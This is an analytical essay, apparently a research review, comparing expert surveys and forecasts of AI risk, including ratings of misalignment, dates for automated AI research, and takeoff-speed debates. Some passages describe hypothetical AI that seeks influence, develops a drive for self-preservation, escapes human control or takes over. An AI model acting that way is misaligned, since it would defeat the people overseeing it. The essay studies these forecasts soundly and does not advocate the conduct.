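Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so a difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who rated them. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 for power centralisation.

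People often choose a field because they worry about it. This probably inflates some risk estimates proportionally more than others, which could change the ranking. Someone might study transparency because it is technically interesting, whereas few people would spend years on AI-assisted bioweapons without thinking them a serious danger.

The researchers defend the choice by arguing that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 fairly technical risks apart. That seems right for the definitions and mechanisms, but it is less convincing for the probabilities, because someone who knows a great deal about one danger may have no idea whether it is more likely than another.

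A separate question provides a partial check. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years.

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Weapons and power centralisation rank high for both concern and severity, which is some evidence that their high ratings didn't come only from specialists. Two of the other three top concerns, which are about what people believe and whether they can still agree on basic facts, are not in the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

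If each expert had picked three risks at random, every risk would have got about 12.5%, and the most popular choice got only about twice that. "Concern" also mixes likelihood with severity. An expert might choose overreliance because it is almost certain to do some harm, and misalignment because it might do enormous harm. The answers are useful for showing which risks experts want people to pay attention to, but they don't measure how likely each risk is.

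### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

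When asked whether we can always turn off badly behaved AI, academics averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and safety researchers averaged 1.29. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how serious the risks are and what could cause them.

The least concerned experts also knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Field concludes that better explanations of such ideas should come first. That might help, but low concern could also be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.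 The comparison between the groups is also uncertain, because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

The split probably affects some dangers more than others. A person who sees AI as a tool can still expect terrorists to misuse it or employers to replace workers with it, but will likely doubt that it will escape control. If so, loss of control would rank high in a panel of safety researchers and low in a panel of engineers, while the rankings of the other dangers would differ less. Field didn't ask experts to rank the dangers, so this is only a prediction.

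The Delphi study's average of 17% for misalignment may leave out the views of many sceptics, because people who think AI will never have goals of its own are unlikely to describe themselves as experts on AI systems that pursue their own goals. The comments show that some sceptics did take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar division over loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe.

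### An earlier attempt at a ranking

Disagreement is nearly as wide among people who already take existential risk seriously. In August 2020, researchers sent a survey to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations and got 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation:

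- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems that have learned to seek influence turn on people once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people actually want, and people gradually lose influence.
- AI makes a war between humans far worse, or causes one.
- People deliberately misuse AI, other than in such a war.
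- Something else happens.

The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. (Medians needn't add up to 100%.) Individual estimates varied much more than the medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

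The three scenarios about misaligned AI had a median combined probability of 50%. Even in a group selected for its interest in AI safety, the typical respondent thought war, misuse and unlisted scenarios together were about as likely to be responsible as misaligned AI.

The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and its respondents came from a small community. But its question is better suited to comparing scenarios than the Delphi study's. The scenario descriptions prevented most double counting, and the same people compared all the scenarios, although the researchers asked them to skip any they had considered for less than an hour. The survey measured only relative likelihood, given a catastrophe of one level of severity, so it doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is or when it would happen.

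### From 21.5% to 3%

According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Neither group is necessarily wrong, because the estimates cover different outcomes and different periods.

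The longer period makes the contrast look even stranger, because an event has more chances to happen in a century than in five years. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 3% would be about 0.2% every five years, or around a hundredth of the Delphi figure. (Nobody has to believe that the risk is spread evenly. Many people would expect most of it to come after AI becomes far more capable.)

Different definitions could explain most of the gap. Extinction means everyone dies, while the Delphi threshold requires a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Someone could consistently hold both views by believing that about one in a hundred such catastrophes would end in extinction.

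Forecasting tournaments have also asked about less extreme disasters, in one case using a threshold of 800 million deaths. Estimates for 2030 across these tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The time horizons are similar, but the size of the disaster and the people answering differ. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) do. We can't tell how much each difference contributes without asking both groups the same question.

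The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is weak support, since 2% and 20% are also within an order of magnitude. A government might treat those two risks very differently, and a tenfold error in one risk category but not another could easily reverse the order of the two categories.

### Objections to asking

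Critics have raised broader objections to surveys of AI risk, many of them in response to a poll of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts. Half of those who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions named no mechanism and didn't make clear what the AI could do or when. Two people who both answer 5% might therefore be imagining different events.

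The Delphi study only partly addresses this. It gives each risk a definition and a date, and the experts could read one another's reasons. But "dangerous capabilities" still includes everything from persuasion to weapons design, and the researchers admit that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts poll. He objected that many questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that AI better than humans at every task would eventually exist. He also doubts that most respondents analyse the risks carefully before answering. Katja Grace, who led the poll, replies that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential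 risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good defence of the poll as a measure of opinion, but it doesn't address Dietterich's doubt about whether the opinion is good evidence of the risk.

Who replies may also skew the results. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its poll, and roughly one in seven answered. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who didn't, suspects that such polls attract people who get less email or are keen to make their views heard. AI Impacts had tried to widen its sample by including more conferences, but Mitchell notes that it still left out the main ones on AI and ethics.

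The Delphi study had a similar problem. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. If the people who didn't reply would have given dangerous capabilities 10% on average, the figure for everyone invited would be about 12%, not 21.5%, but their actual views are unknown. As with specialists' worries about their own fields, a bias that affected all the risks equally would distort the totals but not the order. The order would be less reliable if, for example, people worried about weapons were especially likely to reply.

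These objections are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers, but they don't show that the true risks are lower, despite the article's title. A vague question can lead people to overlook a danger as easily as to exaggerate it.

### From likelihood to order

None of these surveys asked which catastrophe would come first, and the Delphi study's five-year probabilities are a poor substitute. Suppose dangerous capabilities and misalignment were separate, independent dangers, each with a constant hazard rate matching its five-year estimate (21.5% and 17%). Dangerous capabilities would then come first in about 56% of the cases where either happened, which is close to even odds. The same calculation gives a 51% chance that dangerous capabilities would come before weapons and cyberattacks.

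The hazard rates probably aren't constant, either. If a catastrophe from misalignment requires more capable AI than a cyberattack does, most of its 17% probability falls towards the end of the five years. So two risks with the same five-year probability could have a fairly predictable order that the survey wouldn't show.

The experts also finished answering in November 2025, before OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity and before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those events might have raised their estimates for weapons and misalignment, or reassured experts who had expected worse by then. Surveying the same people again would show which. A new round could also ask them which of two catastrophes they expect first, and let them answer "neither".

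## Forecasts of dates and how they have performed

Some forecasters give dates, but nearly all of them predict when AI will be able to do something. Far fewer predict when it will be widely adopted, and hardly any predict when the harm will occur.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extend a trend. METR tracks an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. Extending that trend gives only the date when models would reach a given horizon. To predict when AI will replace programmers, a forecaster also has to guess what horizon that would require, and it isn't clear that any particular length would be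 enough.

For this reason the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives most weight to a different trend, "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the simple version of the model, the extra speed from AI, defined as uplift minus one, grows exponentially (an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guesses that uplift is 2 today, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May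 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April. The same calculation gives 44 months if today's uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

More elaborate models add the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion, limited by computing power, human labour and training time. They usually forecast when AI R&D will be automated. The AI Futures Project's main model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8, and warns that one parameter in the larger model could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon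 get easier. The AI Futures Project has since added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon, partly to rely less on it.

Expert panels can estimate dates for any kind of event, including effects on jobs and growth, but the median answer doesn't show how the experts reached it. Prediction markets and forecasting sites keep their estimates up to date as people trade or revise. On Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. These methods suit events with clear criteria, because someone has to be able to judge how each question resolved. Prediction markets are particularly unsuited to extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a payout.

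### The newest dates

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates years earlier, largely because of one METR report on Anthropic. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

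METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. As Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, much more than a doubling of progress. Either they overestimate the help or something else, such as computing power for experiments, is holding research back. METR found no bottleneck serious enough to prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

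The AI Futures Project responded with new forecasts for two milestones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as an AI that matches the top human researchers and fully automates AI R&D, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (thezvi), the project's forecasters all expect the first to arrive in 2027 and give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the first had been about 2030. Since AI that does all of AI research must also do the coding, the new forecast implies automated coding by 2027.

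The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project judged that the world was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and in November that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of that scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but these revisions suggest that the dates could easily be wrong by several years.

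Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research is more cautious. The newsletter Multiplier quotes Greenblatt as giving a 25% chance of fully automated AI R&D by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. These estimates may already be out of date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

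The most recent forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and published the results in its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Event | Forecast | Forecaster | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
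| Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Full automation of AI R&D | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 | Greenblatt, quoted by Multiplier | None stated |
| 99% automation of AI R&D | About 2032 | METR | The model's own |
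| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 | Superforecasters on the panel | It happens this century |
| The same | Median of 2050 | Experts on the panel | It happens this century |

Every row is about capability. An AI could pass all of these milestones before most employers had changed anything.

### Why the dates are twenty years apart

Different definitions could explain much of the gap between Greenblatt and the panel. Greenblatt's forecast is about automating AI research, a single field in which computers can check many of the results. The panel's question covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the condition would not be met if AI still fell short in psychotherapy. Someone could accept both medians by expecting the last occupations to take 19 years longer than AI research.

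That explanation doesn't work for the AI Futures Project. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, although "virtually all" allows slightly more exceptions than "every". The project still gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, about two decades before the panel's medians for the easier milestone.

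The assumptions don't explain the gap either. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone won't come this century, and gives a median date of 2050 assuming that it will. That person's overall probability by 2050 is 40%, so the median without the assumption would be later. The AI Futures Project's assumption of no slowdown makes its dates earlier, but Lifland estimates that a mild slowdown would add only a few months. A long international pause could account for two decades, but there would have to be evidence in the panel's report that its members expected one.

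Timing explains a little more of the difference, because the panel answered before METR's report, which moved Lifland's median by about three years. The rest is probably a real disagreement about how quickly progress in AI research, or on tests, leads to AI that is good at everything else.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a reason to favour later dates. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could handle with 80% reliability at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

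Naam and METR could both be right. METR's doubling is for easily measured tasks at a different company, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. The objection also matters more for some dates than others. If many AI research tasks are easy to check, AI research could be automated while most office work was still too messy for AI to do alone.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

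| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
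| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was even further off. Todd also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, and gave the mathematics breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

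The six failures in the table have a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and then the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. While scores on a test are still low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly quickly. If forecasters made many errors because they misjudged one trend, those errors are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

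Moving every forecast forward by the same amount would also be a mistake. Todd predicted $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may be too high.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. Overall, though, progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project thinks its biggest error was in forecasting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although it now doubts that it chose a good measure. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. So the scenario did better on the technology than on how people and governments would react to it, and many of the dangers depend on both.

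### From benchmarks to harm

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very quickly from the prediction that it would transform the world. The first has clearly come true, but the second hasn't so far. Forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated the improvement but were still right about GDP and employment. If someone had told them in early 2025 how capable AI would be by now, many would probably have predicted larger economic effects and been wrong. They may also have underestimated how long AI would take to affect the economy.

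A benchmark error therefore reveals more about a harm when fewer other things have to happen first. It is most informative for cyberattacks, which have the fewest other prerequisites, and much less informative for biological attacks or loss of control. Revenue is a more direct measure of adoption than a test score, because it comes from people paying to use AI. But a company might buy AI to do extra work and keep all its staff, so revenue is still a poor guide to the date of mass job loss.

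A few people do forecast harm directly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a "reasonable chance" that AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government in six months. Lifland worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, a forecast of the point of no return. Neither gives a numerical probability, so their forecasts will be hard to score later. Mother Jones reports that even within the AI safety community, most people still expect such extreme risks to be years away.

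### Planning without a date

In the 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends planning with a wide distribution of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

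One of Ord's reasons is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range of dates has to believe that experts whose forecasts fall outside it are almost certainly wrong, although those experts may know things that nobody else is in a good position to judge. His other reason is that many experts have wide distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

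Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that works only in that term would have a 65% chance of failing.

A wide distribution doesn't entitle a government to pick whichever date it finds convenient. If experts said a volcano had a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor couldn't responsibly ignore it because an eruption was unlikely. Nor can a government wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because by then it may have only crude measures left. Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. A book might need five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that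 time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. (Whether work for the early years deserves extra weight is a separate question, which depends on leverage.)

The argument is weakest on how much weight to give each expert. Superforecasters predicted benchmark results badly, so their late dates for capability deserve less weight than they did in 2025. They predicted GDP and employment well, so their views on economic effects needn't lose any weight. This weighting makes the distribution for capability somewhat earlier and narrower than a simple mixture of everyone's views, but it would still cover many years. thezvi, who takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously, reaches a similar practical conclusion, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027.

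### Which errors change the order

Only some kinds of mistakes about dates also change the order of the risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI good enough to replace many workers is two years away and employers need three more years to adopt it. Suppose also that AI capable of escaping control is six years away and escapes as soon as it exists.

| What happens | Mass job loss | Loss of control | Which comes first |
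|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | Year 5 | Year 6 | Mass job loss |
| Both events come a year early | Year 4 | Year 5 | Mass job loss |
| Employers need five years, not three | Year 7 | Year 6 | Loss of control |
| AI improves twice as fast, but employers still need three years | Year 4 | Year 3 | Loss of control |

An error that shifts both dates equally doesn't change their order, but a forecaster who is exactly right about the technology can still get the order wrong by misjudging one of the delays.

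In the last row, faster progress affects both dangers but unequally, bringing the date of job loss forward by one year and the date of loss of control forward by three. In a real example of unequal effects, Lifland estimates that if companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about 2 months later and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI about 3.5 to 5 months later. The order stays the same because the milestone that moves more was already the later one.

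The errors Todd found are most like those in the last row, because AI improved faster than forecasters expected while its effects on employment stayed small. An order from early 2025 should therefore be revised to move risks that depend mainly on capability closer to the front, relative to those that depend on how quickly employers change.

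## Will powerful agents arrive before wider change?

If AI keeps improving faster than employers and governments change, AI far beyond human ability could arrive in a world that looks much like today's. Some researchers expect this. Others expect AI to reshape the economy or the way people make decisions well before then, and still others expect adoption to take decades however good the AI gets. Even if researchers settled this disagreement about order and speed, we still wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be.

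### Two routes to agents first

The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, leading to an intelligence explosion. This scenario requires very few organisations to adopt AI, mainly AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one immediately. Hospitals and factories could lag years behind without slowing the loop. A company with superintelligence could then use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. None of this requires a sudden jump, because steady exponential growth can also be extremely fast.

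Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reaches the same order from nearly the opposite premise in *Foom & Doom 1*. ("Foom" is slang for AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.) Byrnes thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

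A formula that Byrnes takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the difference clearer:

speed of improvement = effort spent on improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

The AI Futures Project expects the difficulty to be high and rising, but thinks AI researchers will add effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be very low once the new algorithm does anything impressive. He guesses that reaching superintelligence would then require 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. The work would take at most two years, and possibly less than a week, even if AI did none of the research.

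His reason is that language models learn by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. The new kind of AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it well past that level.

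The world would have almost no warning. Until the last two years before superintelligence, the new AI would be less useful than language models, so hardly anyone would notice it. Byrnes also thinks a single gaming graphics card could train it, so its developers wouldn't need customers to pay for computing power. They might reach superintelligence while still testing the system, before using it for anything.

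Nobody has found this algorithm, which is the obvious weakness of the argument. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, and his date of 5 to 25 years from now is a loose guess. He also expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines. That prediction looks poor now that AI has solved a famous open problem in mathematics. But even if he is wrong about language models, he could still be right that a much more efficient algorithm exists, and language models might help people find it sooner.

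Byrnes's dates are also in some tension with the order he predicts. If the new algorithm is 25 years away, ordinary AI has that long to change the world first. He expects language models to become cheaper and far more common in the meantime, but thinks people will take them for granted, as they do mobile phones.

### The case for earlier wide change

Forethought considers two arguments for concentrating on the path where agents come first. One is that progress towards AGI will be too fast, or too abrupt, for other transformative technologies to develop and spread beforehand. Forethought gives three replies:

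- Today's AI already seems close to what some large changes would require.
- Technologies rarely make big jumps, so AI that falls short of AGI should be good enough to change a great deal.
- Adoption can be slow for years and then sudden, once the technology is good enough.

Anthropic's experience supports the first reply. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves again. Within weeks, its Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and the hard part of cyber defence became fixing flaws fast enough.

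The reply about jumps works better against Byrnes than against the AI Futures Project, which doesn't assume a jump. All three replies make it likely that AI could cause large changes before superintelligence exists, but they leave open whether there would be enough time for those changes to happen. If AI went from its present level to superintelligence in 18 months, even fairly quick adoption might come too late.

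The other argument is about leverage, meaning how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario happens. If agents come first, few other people will have prepared, so each person who does could make an unusually large difference. Forethought agrees that neglect increases leverage, but it sees extra leverage on other paths too, and thinks people are often poorly placed to help if an intelligence explosion comes without warning. High leverage can justify working on a scenario, but it doesn't make that scenario more likely. Forethought doesn't consider it clearly wrong to focus on agents coming first, but it doesn't find the case for doing so very robust.

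### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in "AI as Normal Technology". Despite the title, they expect AI to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They think this will take decades because the pace of adoption limits how quickly AI can do good or harm.

Narayanan restated the argument at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has hardly begun even in software. When electricity reached factories, owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, with disappointing results. They took 40 years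 to work out that they should rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line, which also meant changing how they hired and trained people.

Software engineering shows why a very capable model may have a modest effect. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI does a share p of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the job gets done 1/(1 − p) times as fast, which is a version of Amdahl's law. When p is a third, the job gets done 1.5 times as fast.

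Unreliability also slows the adoption of agents. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer could safely hand those over. If it instead fails at any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check all its work.

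The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. Few hospitals use advanced AI to predict sepsis, but one survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected people to test AI on less important work before trusting it with more important work. The project offers Grok as a counterexample. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" after a careless update, but millions of people were soon using it again.

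Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which is a more serious gap. An army in an arms race has strong reasons to adopt AI early, and it can do great damage without reorganising the economy. We can therefore infer little from their argument about the danger of war, or of a seizure of power with automated forces.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how much AI could achieve with greater intelligence. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The project sees no reason for performance to stop exactly at the human level, since the best human forecasters have kept improving with better methods and tools.

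Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which self-improving AI could cause. But he doubts that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence or to sudden mass unemployment. Medical treatments would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. This argument is persuasive about medicine and jobs, but less so about an agent that escapes human control, because it wouldn't have to wait for clinical trials.

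If adoption is slow, powerful agents could arrive before wider change. Suppose Narayanan is right that organisations need a couple of decades to adapt, and the AI Futures Project is right that self-improvement will begin within 10 years and lead quickly to superintelligence. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion because they also reject the project's view of self-improvement. Conversely, the project's own evidence that doctors and lawyers adopt AI quickly makes large changes before superintelligence more likely.

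### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected to see

Much of this dispute goes back to an online exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) about "takeoff speed", or how quickly AI would go from modest effects to overwhelming ones. Christiano had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% to 4% at the time. If he is right, people will see an extraordinary economic boom before the most extreme changes begin.

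Christiano argues that slightly worse versions of a powerful AI will come first. If an AI could improve itself enough to take over in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so it would already have changed everything. He expected coding assistants to get steadily more useful, AI to gradually automate AI research, and investment to reach trillions of dollars. With so much money at stake, companies would already have found most of the easy improvements.

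Even this "slow" takeoff ends quickly. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into 12 months. Some physical limit would stop this, but society would still have very little time to adapt at the end.

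Eliezer Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone. One reason was that regulation and bureaucracy keep small improvements from having much effect. People could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference if approval still took years. Another was that feedback loops have thresholds. If each fission in a nuclear reactor causes 0.999 new fissions on average, less than 0.01% of the original activity is left after 10,000 rounds, but if each causes 1.001, activity grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny improvement in an AI that improves itself could make a similar difference.

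Yudkowsky also thought the decisive system might be a strange prototype from a part of the field where few people had invested, much as the Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of transport spending. Byrnes's scenario is a detailed version of this idea.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Neither would have been very surprised if coding assistants had stagnated for five years, and Yudkowsky's view also allowed for a huge leap in two years. They differed on a few things that people could observe before the world ended. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that would happen only after that point, and that trillions of dollars in AI investment and revenue were "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He agreed that 10% economic growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of the scenario Christiano expected.

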